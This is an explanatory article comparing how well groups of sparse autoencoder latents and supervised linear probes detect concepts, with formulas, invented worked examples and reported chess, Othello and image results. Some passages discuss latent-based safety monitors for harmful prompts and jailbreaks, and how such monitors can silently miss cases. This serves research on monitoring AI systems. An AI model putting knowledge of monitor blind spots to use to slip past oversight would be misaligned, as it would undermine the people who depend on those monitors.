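# How well a group of sparse autoencoder latents detects one concept, compared with a supervised linear probe

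## Sparse latents, linear probes and the concept both are asked to detect

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that represents the internal state of a larger neural network with a small number of active units, called latents. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs, use SAEs to look for concepts such as French text, dogs, or requests for help with a crime inside language and image models. A linear probe is a simpler tool for the same job, a classifier trained on examples labeled as containing the concept or lacking it. A latent that represents a concept should be able to detect it. But several latents often represent one concept, so a fair comparison uses them together and tests them on the same examples as the linear probe.

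### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its activation. Many image models do the same with small patches of a picture. Later layers use only these activations, so if the model's output depends on the text being French, the activations must contain that information in some form.

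The usual assumption about its form is the linear representation hypothesis: each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote this as a sum. If feature i is present with strength x_i and has direction d_i, then

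a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

The strengths may depend on the input in complicated ways. Only the last step, from strengths to activation, is linear. The hypothesis is an approximation, and some concepts may not fit it. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss experiments in which the days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, although the interpretation of that circle is disputed.

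Researchers call whatever a network represents in this way a "feature", though the term's meaning is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third without committing to it. For detection, a concept is something that a person names, and a person decides which examples count. The network may not have a single feature that matches the concept.

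### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because the directions overlap a little, a feature that is present also registers faintly along the directions of features that are absent. Sparsity limits this interference, since most features are absent from most inputs and overlapping features seldom occur together.

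Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a very small network with two dimensions and five artificial features of unequal importance. When the features were often present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

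Shi and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand. Three features are represented by unit vectors in a plane, at 120° to one another, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only one feature is present, with strength t, the activation's dot products with the three vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the strengths of all three features exactly from a two-dimensional activation. But if all three features are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish it from the activation of an input with no features.

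### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. It turns the D coordinates of an activation a into a much longer list f of L values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The upper line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc has one row of D numbers for each latent. The encoder takes the dot product of that row with a, adds the latent's bias from b_enc, and applies the function σ, which either keeps the result or sets it to zero. The common choice of σ is the ReLU, which sets every negative number to zero, as in the example of the three directions. A variant, the JumpReLU, also zeroes positive numbers below a threshold learned separately for each latent. A latent fires when its value in f is above zero.

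The lower line is the decoder. Its matrix W_dec has one column for each latent, and each column is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction â is the sum of the firing latents' columns, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a fixed offset b_dec. A latent's encoder row determines when it fires and its decoder column determines what it adds, but the design doesn't require the two to represent the same thing.

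Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make a loss small over a large number of activations:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ S(f)

The squared distance between a and â penalises poor reconstruction. S(f) penalises activity, and in the standard version it is the sum of the absolute values in f. λ sets the balance between the two, which is a trade-off because letting more latents fire usually improves reconstruction. Some designs omit S(f), such as the TopK autoencoder, which keeps the k largest values for each activation and zeroes the rest. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, also allows for an auxiliary term that discourages latents from never firing.

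Researchers also call a trained SAE a dictionary, and describe it by its width (the number of latents, L) and its L0 (the average number of latents that fire on one activation). *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines SAEs, including one with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59, so fewer than one latent in 250 fires on a typical token. That SAE belongs to Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models.

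Whoever trains the dictionary chooses its width and controls L0, either directly or through λ. Neither number is a count of the concepts in the model. Shi and colleagues stress this, and cite a dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were live.

The sparse autoencoder's training loss doesn't refer to any concept. After training, a researcher looks at the inputs on which a latent fires most strongly and proposes a description, such as "French text" or "words that start with S". The description is also a guess about how the latent behaves on every other input, and it may be wrong.

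### The linear probe

A linear probe starts from the concept. A researcher collects examples, labels each one as positive or negative, records the model's activation on each, and fits a weight vector w and a number b so that the score

s = w · a + b

comes out high on the positives and low on the negatives. The usual fitting method, logistic regression, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The whole detector is one direction and one offset.

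The probe's direction w may differ from the concept's own direction, d_c. If the activation is a sum of features, as above, the dot product w · a contains the value of the concept's feature multiplied by w · d_c, plus a contribution x_j(w · d_j) from every other feature j present. Training can adjust w to shrink these other contributions, but it can also fit w to accidents of the training data. For example, if most harmful prompts in a collection happen to end with a bracket, putting weight on the bracket lowers the training error. A high score on test examples shows that the information can be read from the activation, but does not show whether the model uses it.

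The labels have to define a concept such as harmful intent precisely. In a 2025 comparison of SAEs with probes, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, counted a prompt as harmful if the user asks the model for something harmful or for help in causing harm. The label stays the same when a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) succeeds and the model complies, so detecting harmful intent is different from detecting refusal. Because a prompt has many tokens, each with its own activations, a detector for whole prompts has to combine values across tokens, for example by taking the highest, or read one fixed position.

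The dictionary trains without any such definition. Labels come in later, if at all, when someone chooses which latents will represent harmful intent and how to combine them, either by flagging a prompt when any of them fires or by training a small classifier on their values. Given this difference, Smith and colleagues thought it unsurprising that a probe would do better on examples like those it trained on. They hoped that a detector built from a few SAE latents might generalize better to prompts from a new source, because it has less capacity than a full probe to fit the quirks of a training set. They later became less sure of this argument.

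### Counting the misses

Take an invented detector and 1,000 test prompts, of which 100 carry harmful intent.

| | Detector fires | Detector silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No harmful intent | 20 | 880 | 900 |

Precision is the share of detections that are right, here 60 of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector catches, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by firing on everything or by firing only when the case is obvious. Accuracy is much less informative here, because this detector is right on 94% of the prompts and one that never fired would be right on 90%.

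These measures apply to a single latent as well as to a probe. For instance, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a binary classifier whose output is positive whenever the latent's value is above zero, and compute its precision, recall and F1 against features whose presence they control.

All three depend on the threshold. Raising it usually increases precision and lowers recall. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the detector in the table outputs only "fires" or "silent", its AUC is 0.79. About 40% of all pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt are ties, nearly all because the detector is silent on both. Ties matter for latents because their value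 is exactly zero on most inputs, whereas a probe gives every input a graded score.

AUC also doesn't reflect how rare harmful prompts are, which matters to a monitor's operator. If the same detector, with the same recall and false alarm rate, ran on traffic in which one prompt in a thousand is harmful, its AUC would still be 0.79, but its precision would drop from 75% to below 3%.

### Split, absorbed or lost

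When latents miss cases that a probe catches, the dictionary may have done one of three things to the concept.

- Feature splitting divides a concept among several latents, each covering a recognisable part of it, as when one latent fires on words with a capital L at the start and another on words with a small one.
- Feature absorption leaves a general latent silent on some cases of its concept because a more specific latent carries the concept's direction there, as when a latent for words that start with S stays silent on "short" and a latent for the word "short" fires in its place.
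- Loss leaves the information out of the reconstruction altogether, so that it survives only in the error a − â, beyond the reach of every latent.

In their critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive latent does not prove that the information is absent from the activation.

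Suppose a developer builds a safety monitor from a handful of latents that fire on harmful requests. Every example the developer inspects may look right, because they start from cases where the latents fire. The latents do not fire on the forty misses in the table, so the developer can find these only by using labelled positives from another source. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern about bias and deceptive behaviour, where users need to be confident that the latents track the behaviour in full.

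A developer who already has labels for a concept can train a probe and doesn't need a dictionary of latents. But a dictionary also offers candidates for concepts that nobody has thought to label, and for those there is no probe to compare with. Testing latents on labelled concepts helps researchers estimate how far to trust them where no such check exists. Researchers also can't compare latents with a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. Smith and colleagues chose a practical detection task partly for that reason. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had a further reason: the promising applications they reviewed were each a detailed study of a single example, with baselines of uneven rigour.

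The remedy for missed cases depends on their cause. If splitting has spread the concept across several latents, adding the remaining ones to the group recovers the missed cases. Recovering absorbed cases also requires finding the specific latents that fire in place of the group, and a latent for the word "short" does not look like part of a detector for the letter S. If the dictionary has lost the information, no choice of latents helps, and the developer needs a different dictionary or has to use the activation itself.

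## How a group of latents is scored against a probe

Researchers have to measure how much worse a group of latents does than a probe before they can find out why the group misses cases. This means choosing which examples to use, which layer and tokens to read, which latents to include, how to combine them, and where to set the threshold. Some of these choices favour the latents and some favour the probe.

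### Examples, layer and tokens

The negative examples determine which concept the test is about. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a detector for politicians. A detector for anything political will pass the test if every example is a person's name, and a detector for people will pass if the negatives are random words. The study trained probes on small sets of neurons, which are units of the language model itself, and later studies of latents use its procedure.

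In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 of the language model Gemma 2 9B because the baseline methods, which read the raw activation, scored best there. Smith and colleagues used the same layer in the chat version of that model because they found probing most reliable there. Choosing the layer by the baselines' score gives the probe on raw activations a small advantage, since the latents might have done better at another layer. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) treated the layer as another setting to tune.

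Studies differ in how they get one answer from a prompt's many tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token, which comes after all the relevant text. Smith and colleagues usually took each latent's highest value in the prompt, and found that reading only the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for dictionaries, tried both the mean and the maximum over tokens and kept the mean because it was slightly more accurate. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a value pooled across the tokens of a French passage cannot distinguish a unit for French nouns from a unit for French verbs.

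Taking the maximum across tokens works better for latents than for raw activations. A latent's value is zero or positive, so its maximum is its strongest activation in the prompt. A single coordinate of a raw activation usually has no meaning by itself, and a vector of every coordinate's maximum mixes numbers from unrelated tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled raw activations this way, the baseline did poorly, so they also gave the probe a learned weighting of the tokens. A simpler fix is to compute the probe's score at every token and keep the highest.

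### Selecting the latents

The most common selection rule compares a latent's average value on the two classes. Let z_ji be the value of latent i on training example j, T₁ the positive examples and T₀ the negative ones. Each latent gets the score

m_i = | (1/|T₁|) Σ_{j∈T₁} z_ji − (1/|T₀|) Σ_{j∈T₀} z_ji |

and the gathered set S consists of the k latents with the largest m_i. Because of the absolute value, S can include latents that fire mostly on negatives. A trained classifier can give those a negative weight, but an OR rule has to leave them out.

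This ranking depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as how often. Suppose one latent has the value 40 on one positive in twenty and 0 on the rest, another has the value 1 on every positive, and neither fires on negatives. The mean differences are 2 and 1, so the first latent ranks higher even though it misses 95% of the positives and the second detects them all.

A second method uses a classifier to select the latents. The researcher fits a logistic regression on all the latents with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes most weights to zero. The researcher then takes the k latents with the largest remaining weights and fits a new probe on those alone. The refit matters because the penalty shrank the original weights, and because those weights were fitted for a classifier that could also use the other latents. Chanin and colleagues selected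 latents this way, with k from 1 to 15.

Neither method is guaranteed to find the best set. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose ten latents from 16,000, and finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Gurnee and colleagues could prove that a set was optimal only for small k. For larger k they used a shortcut, repeatedly refitting the probe and dropping the neurons with the smallest weights. They found that the mean difference worked about as well as the more elaborate rules, which is why the SAEBench team adopted it.

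If latents are ranked one at a time and combined with an OR rule, the top ten may all fire on the same easy cases. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) instead build the set step by step, in a study of image models titled *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They count a latent as on when its value is above zero, and first take the latent that best matches the positives. They then remove the positives it covers and take the latent that best matches the rest. Firing on a positive that is already covered now counts as an error, so the procedure favours latents that add something new. It stops when the F1 of the union no longer rises. Klotz and colleagues recommend weighting precision above recall when comparing candidates, since other latents can supply the recall that one lacks.

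Different selection rules can produce very different sets. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares neurons selected with an L1 penalty to neurons selected by individual AUC, using the same data. Of the neurons selected by either method, 5% to 19% were selected by both. The overlap may differ for latents, since these were neurons in an older language model, but the result is a reason not to treat one selected set as the definitive latents for a concept.

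All these rules use labels, so the gathered set is partly supervised. With many thousands of candidates, some latents will match a small training set by chance. Klotz and colleagues estimate this effect by running the same selection on an untrained dictionary with random weights and subtracting its score. For large sets, a random selection is a useful second control. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) uses neurons to detect false statements by language models. In one of its tests, chosen neurons beat random ones from the same layers only in sets of up to 64 neurons for one model and 128 for another, and never for a third. Latents are inactive far more often than neurons, so a random set of latents may recover less, but researchers who gather hundreds of them should check.

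A researcher can also select latents by reading descriptions of them instead of using labels. A language model writes a short description of each latent from the text on which it fires, and a person or another model picks the latents whose descriptions fit the concept. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, defended this kind of test in the discussion of Smith and colleagues' study. In his view, an experiment that uses human understanding to choose latents tests something that interpretability might really offer, whereas a probe limited to a few latents by labels is just a regularised probe.

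Choosing latents by their descriptions can fail because the descriptions are often wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone choosing latents for Italy by description would miss it. In their own experiment with descriptions, they first used labels to select the eight latents with the largest mean difference, then had a language model rank those eight by relevance.

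### Six read-outs

After choosing the set of latents, the researcher needs a rule that turns activations into answers. Below, f_i is the value of latent i, t and t_i are thresholds, and v, w, b and c are numbers learned in training. As before, L is the number of latents and D is the number of coordinates in an activation.

| Read-out | Positive when | What the labels determine |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | f_i > t | the choice of latent, t |
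| OR rule | f_i > t_i for at least one i in S | S, the thresholds |
| k-latent probe | Σ_{i∈S} v_i f_i + c > 0 | S, k weights, one offset |
| Full-code probe | v · f + c > 0 | L weights, one offset |
| Reconstruction probe | w · â + b > 0 | D weights, one offset |
| Raw linear probe | w · a + b > 0 | D weights, one offset |

The OR rule is the only multi-latent read-out that can work without labels, provided S is chosen using written descriptions and every threshold is zero.

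Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) gave an early formal version of the OR rule in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They studied models trained on lists of chess and Othello moves, where the true state of the board is always known. For each fact about the board, such as a knight on f3, they gathered every latent that detected it with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 training games. The rule counted the fact as present when any of those latents fired above a fixed fraction of its own maximum value. Such a latent may respond to only one common arrangement of pieces, so high recall requires combining the latents.

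Unlike the OR rule, the k-latent probe can weight one latent more heavily than another, add up weak evidence from two that barely fire, and give a negative weight to a latent that fires on lookalike negatives to cancel a false positive. When all thresholds are zero, the OR rule is a special case of this probe with equal weights, because latent values are never negative and their sum is therefore above zero exactly when at least one latent fires. This equivalence no longer holds when the thresholds are positive. If two latents each reach only 0.9 of their threshold, the OR rule does not flag the input, but a weighted sum may well flag it.

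### An invented example of the OR rule

In an invented example, a test has 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are positive. The group has three latents, and no two fire on the same input. Latent A fires on 60 positives and 9 negatives, B on 25 positives and 18 negatives, and C on 5 positives and 45 negatives.

| Gathered set | True detections | False detections | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
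| A | 60 | 9 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| A and B | 85 | 27 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| A, B and C | 90 | 72 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Recall rises with each added latent. Under an OR rule it can never fall, because a new latent only adds detections. Precision falls whenever the new detections are less precise than the existing ones, as happens here with both B and C. Adding B still raises F1, but adding C lowers it to below the F1 of latent A alone.

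A simple inequality shows when a new latent helps. If P is the number of positives, N the number of detections and TP the number of true ones, then F1 = 2TP/(P + N). Adding p true and q false detections raises F1 exactly when

p/(p + q) > TP/(P + N) = F1/2

Adding a latent raises the union's F1 only if the precision of its new detections is above half the current F1. B raises F1 because its precision on new detections is 0.58 and the threshold is 0.355, while C lowers it, with a precision of 0.10 and a threshold of 0.40. The threshold rises as the union's F1 improves, so a latent that would help a poor detector can harm a good one.

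Latent C fires on 5% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, so it carries no information about the concept. Adding it to the group makes the detector worse but doesn't change the AUC. This is because the AUC of a detector that outputs only "on" or "off" is (1 + recall − false alarm rate)/2, and C raises recall and the false alarm rate by the same amount. The last two rows of the table would therefore look equally good in a study that reported only AUC.

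The result also depends on how the latents are selected. The step-by-step procedure of Klotz and colleagues would add A, then B, then stop because adding C lowers F1. The 0.95 precision rule from the chess study would reject all three latents and detect nothing.

A k-latent probe is safer here because it can weight each latent differently. With each latent treated as on or off, an unpenalised logistic regression would estimate the chance of a positive at 87% where A fires, 58% where B fires, 10% where C fires and 1% where none does. At a 50% cutoff, C firing is not enough for a positive prediction, so the probe's F1 stays at 0.80 with C in the set. The OR rule's F1 drops by 0.11 on the same three latents because the rule predicts a positive wherever any of them fires.

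### Thresholds and held-out data

A fair comparison needs three separate portions of data. The researcher selects the latents and fits the weights on the training portion, then uses the validation portion to choose the thresholds, the number of latents and the strength of any penalty. The score comes from the test portion. If the researcher selects the latents before splitting the data, the test labels influence the selection and the score will be too high.

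When Kantamneni and colleagues had more than 128 labelled examples, they kept 20% for validation. With 13 to 128 examples, they split the data into six parts and validated on each in turn, and with 4 to 12, they held out two examples at a time. Every test set had at least 100 examples. They acknowledge a slight leak from the test data, because they chose the dictionary and the values of k partly from test scores, although they relied on trends across many datasets. Any resulting bias would favour the latents.

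The chess study by Karvonen and colleagues leaks test data into the score more directly. They identified the high-precision latents on one set of games and tested them on another, but their final score uses the best threshold for each test board. This matters little when ranking dictionaries against each other, because they all have the same advantage. But it would make the union look better than it is when compared with a probe whose threshold was chosen on validation data.

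Smith and colleagues used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation, and another 3,850 for an out-of-distribution test with prompts from other sources and jailbreaks absent from training. Because the test examples differ from the validation examples, the threshold chosen on validation data can be bad for the test even when the procedure is correct. Reporting AUC with F1 helps distinguish a detector that ranks the new prompts badly from one that ranks them well but has a bad threshold.

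Precision and recall on the test set can also indicate what the selected latents represent. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high precision with low recall may mean that the chosen units represent something narrower than the concept, such as French nouns when the concept is French. Low precision with high recall may mean that the units represent something broader, or that they respond to several unrelated things.

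### Why the raw probe is not an upper bound

A group of latents could score higher than a linear probe on the raw activation. A reader in the same discussion as Marks argued that a probe on latents can learn only a subset of what a raw probe can, because the latents contain less information than the activation and are nearly linear in it. The reader is right that the latents f can't contain anything about the input that the activation a lacks, since the encoder computes f from a. But a linear probe can't use everything in a, and the encoder is not linear, so a probe on f may be able to use information that a linear probe on a can't.

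A one-dimensional example shows how a group of latents can outperform a linear probe. Suppose the activation a is 0 for negatives and either 2 or −2, equally often, for positives. A linear probe has only one cutoff, so it either misses half the positives or flags all the negatives. Now take two latents with the values ReLU(a − 1) and ReLU(−a − 1). The first fires only at 2 and the second only at −2, so their union detects every positive and flags no negatives.

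A linear probe on latents can represent things that a raw probe can't because the function σ sets some of the latents' values to zero. Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on the values before that step, because their dictionary kept only 64 of about 512,000 values per token and they suspected that zeroing the others destroyed information. Before σ, the values are W_enc a + b_enc, so any weighted sum of them is a weighted sum of the entries of a, plus a constant. On a single token, a linear probe on those values therefore can't represent anything that a raw probe can't, however many latents it uses. It may still score differently, because a penalty on its weights can lead to a different solution.

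Some of the other read-outs do contain one another. A k-latent probe is a full-code probe with all weights outside S set to zero. A reconstruction probe is also a special case of a full-code probe, as substituting the decoder formula shows:

w · â + b = w · (W_dec f + b_dec) + b = (W_decᵀ w) · f + (w · b_dec + b)

The right-hand side is linear in f, and its weight on latent i is the dot product of w with that latent's decoder column. Training a reconstruction probe sets only the D numbers in w, and the decoder columns then determine the L weights. Training a full-code probe sets all L weights independently, so a full-code probe can represent every reconstruction probe and usually many other classifiers. In the one-dimensional example, with decoder columns of 1 and −1, the reconstruction is 1, −1 or 0. A linear probe on the reconstruction fails just as the raw probe does, but a full-code probe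 succeeds by giving both latents a positive weight.

This relation holds for a single token and for averages over tokens, because averaging before or after decoding gives the same result. It does not hold for the maximum over tokens. If the full-code probe uses each latent's maximum over the prompt, but the reconstruction probe uses activations rebuilt token by token, neither probe is a special case of the other.

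When one family of classifiers contains another, the larger family is certain to do at least as well on the training loss if the weights are not penalised, but it may do better or worse on test data. For example, a full-code probe with 16,000 weights and 4,000 training examples can fit the training labels by memorising chance patterns. Tillman and Mossing got their best results from about 1,000 of their 512,000 latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, however, test AUC rose with the number of latents, k, on almost every dataset, up to the largest set of 512.

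### Dividing the gap

These read-outs make it possible to divide the gap between the raw probe and the OR rule into parts:

raw − OR = (raw − reconstruction) + (reconstruction − full code) + (full code − k-latent) + (k-latent − OR)

The equation is always true, since the middle scores cancel. In an invented example, the F1 scores are 0.95 for the raw probe, 0.90 for the reconstruction probe, 0.92 for the full-code probe, 0.84 for the k-latent probe and 0.80 for the OR rule. The gap between the raw probe and the OR rule is 0.15. The 0.05 drop from the raw probe to the reconstruction probe suggests that the reconstruction loses information. The 0.08 drop from the full-code probe to the k-latent probe suggests that the concept extends to latents outside the set. The 0.04 drop from the k-latent probe to the OR rule comes from counting every latent equally. These drops add up to 0.17, and the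 remaining term is −0.02 because the full-code probe can weight latents in ways that the reconstruction probe cannot.

The raw probe's score minus the reconstruction probe's score measures how much information a linear probe can no longer use after reconstruction. The dictionary may have distorted that information into a form that only a nonlinear classifier can use, or the missing part may never have belonged to the concept. If the raw probe relied on a quirk of the training prompts and the dictionary dropped that quirk, the difference will be positive on similar test prompts even though the concept is intact. The difference turns negative when the reconstruction removes noise that the raw probe had fitted. It also depends on whether the researcher trains a new probe on â or applies the raw probe's w unchanged, since the second method also penalises any shift in the activations. Smith and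 colleagues found that reconstruction probes did significantly worse than raw probes out of distribution.

A large difference between the full-code and k-latent probes suggests that useful latents remain outside the set. These may be further pieces of a split concept, specific latents that have absorbed some of its cases, or latents for something else that tends to accompany the concept, and the difference alone doesn't show which. For example, a full-code probe for harmful intent can use latents for weapons or poisons, which improve the score without representing intent. The size of the difference depends on k and on the selection rule, and a better set of the same size would shrink it, so a single value of k shows little. Chanin and colleagues increase k one latent at a time and treat a clear jump in F1 as a sign that the new latent holds a piece of the concept. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen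 and colleagues set the threshold for such a jump at 0.03. The difference between the two probes is negative when the full-code probe overfits.

The difference in score between the k-latent probe and the OR rule measures everything that weights add, including the use of activation strengths and of latents that fire on negatives. When Kantamneni and colleagues replaced each max-pooled latent value with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise, their probes did worse, so how strongly a latent fires seems to carry some information about the concept beyond whether it fires. The OR rule can still score higher, because logistic regression is fitted to minimise log loss, not to maximise F1, and its weights are unreliable when there are few labels. On prompts from a new source, latents may also fire on the right cases but at different strengths, which harms a probe with fitted weights more than a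 rule that only checks whether any latent is above zero.

Sampling error affects all four terms. A recall of 0.85 measured on 100 positives has a standard error of about 0.04, which is as large as some of the differences in the invented example. Because every read-out is scored on the same inputs, a researcher can resample those inputs many times and recompute each difference. If the read-outs tend to miss the same difficult cases, this gives a narrower range for each difference than treating the scores as independent.

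## The case that a group of latents recovers most of the concept

An SAE is not trained to give each human concept its own latent. Suppose a dictionary for a chess-playing model has thirty latents that respond to a knight on f3, each in a different common arrangement of the other pieces. Each latent alone detects the knight poorly because it misses the other twenty-nine arrangements, but the thirty together may miss very few cases. The best single latent would then score low because the dictionary divides the concept finely, so its score would be a poor guide to how much of the concept the dictionary captures.

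If a group of latents recovers most of a concept, it should detect the concept much better than the best single latent and nearly as well as the linear probe. The same procedure should also fail on random latents and on untrained networks. Otherwise, the number of latents in the group could explain its score.

### Reassembling a chessboard

In the 2024 board-game study, Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on two small language models. One model was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. Linear probes can read theositions of the pieces from both models' activations. For chess, they defined 768 yes-or-no facts, one for each of twelve kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. They trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

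They scored each dictionary in two ways. Coverage lets every fact g use the one latent i and threshold t that detect it best, and averages the results over the set of facts G:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_{g∈G} max_{i,t} F1(latent i at threshold t, g)

A dictionary gets a coverage of 1 only if every fact has a single latent that detects it perfectly. For each fact, board reconstruction instead applies the OR rule to all the latents that met the 0.95 precision requirement, which gives a full predicted board for each position in the held-out games. The score is the F1 of the predicted pieces against the real ones, averaged over boards.

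The best chess scores were 0.48 for coverage, which uses the best single latent, and 0.85 for reconstruction, which uses the OR rule, compared with an F1 of 0.98 for the linear probe. For Othello they were 0.52 and 0.95, compared with 0.99 for the probe. The OR rule therefore reduces the gap to the probe from 0.50 to 0.13 in chess and from 0.47 to 0.04 in Othello. It scored 0.01 on a chess model with random weights, so the high scores depend on what the model has learned.

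Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two scores to latents that detect configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent has low recall for either fact, so it adds little to coverage, but its high precision makes it useful in the group of latents for each fact.

Some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.85 may come from how the two scores weight facts rather than from combining latents. Coverage weights every fact equally, so a rare placement such as a king in the enemy's corner counts as much as a pawn on e4. Reconstruction counts the pieces on boards from real games, so common placements have more weight.

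### Where the OR rule matches the probe

The study gives scores for fourteen more properties, most of them tactical or strategic. The last column below shows the OR rule's score on the chess model with random weights.

| Property | Linear probe | OR rule | Best single latent | OR rule, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Right to castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
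| Right to castle kingside | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Right to castle queenside | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Squares under threat | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| En passant is legal | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| The player has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Positions of the pieces | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Squares open to a legal move | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
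| The player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Two like pieces can reach one square | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| A pin is on the board | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The probe reaches 0.95 on nine of the fifteen properties, and the OR rule comes within 0.04 of the probe on seven of those nine. But some of these properties are easy to detect. Players usually lose their queens and castling rights as a game goes on, so the move number alone predicts much about both, and the OR rule scores 0.95 for the queen even on the random model. Check and en passant are clearer successes, because the OR rule scores zero for both on the random model. But a single latent detects these two almost as well as the group does, so they are weak evidence that combining latents recovers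 a concept.

For the positions of the pieces, this table gives 0.67 and 0.41, but Karvonen and colleagues report 0.85 and 0.48 as their best results and do not explain the discrepancy. The OR rule closes about three quarters of the gap between the best single latent and the probe if we use the higher figures, and a little under half if we use the lower ones.

The OR rule does worse than the best single latent on five properties. For example, it scores 0.27 at detecting that the player can give check, while one latent reaches 0.54. The rule does worse because it requires each latent to have a precision of at least 0.95. Few latents detect this property that precisely, so the gathered set is small or empty and leaves out the latent that does best alone. A latent with far lower precision can still raise a union's F1, so a defender of the view can fairly say that a better selection rule would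 have raised these scores.

Pieces on their starting squares can also inflate scores in chess. Most pieces are still there early in a game, so a latent that tracks only the length of the move list can predict much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues measured this effect with a dictionary for layer 1, where probes find very little information about the board. The OR rule scored 0.52 when they counted pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they left those pieces out, as they did in their main results for piece positions. The 0.85 therefore does not come from these pieces, but a study that included them could report a fairly high score for the OR rule on a layer that hardly represents the board.

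### Attributes of birds and objects in photographs

Board games have exact labels and few of the ambiguities of ordinary concepts. In June 2026, Klotz and colleagues ran a comparable test on photographs annotated by people. The photographs came from CUB, which describes birds by 312 attributes such as bill shape or back colour, and COCO, which lists which of 80 kinds of object appear in everyday scenes. The researchers trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2. They then compared the best single latent for each attribute with an OR rule over a group of up to three latents.

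The groups consistently did better than single latents on both collections. This depended on choosing the latents step by step, so that each new one covers positives the group still misses. Combining the ten latents with the best individual F1 scores worked much worse. With one dictionary of 256 latents on COCO, this simpler method scored 0.08 above an untrained dictionary, while the step-by-step method scored 0.34 above it. With 2,048 latents, the margins were 0.16 and 0.40. A group may therefore score poorly because its latents were poorly chosen.

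On the bird attributes, which require fine distinctions, every type of SAE scored well below the linear probe, even with latents grouped under an OR rule. The limit of three latents per group explains little of this gap, because scores levelled off beyond three. When the researchers allowed groups of up to twenty on one dictionary, F1 stopped rising at five latents or fewer for half of the attributes.

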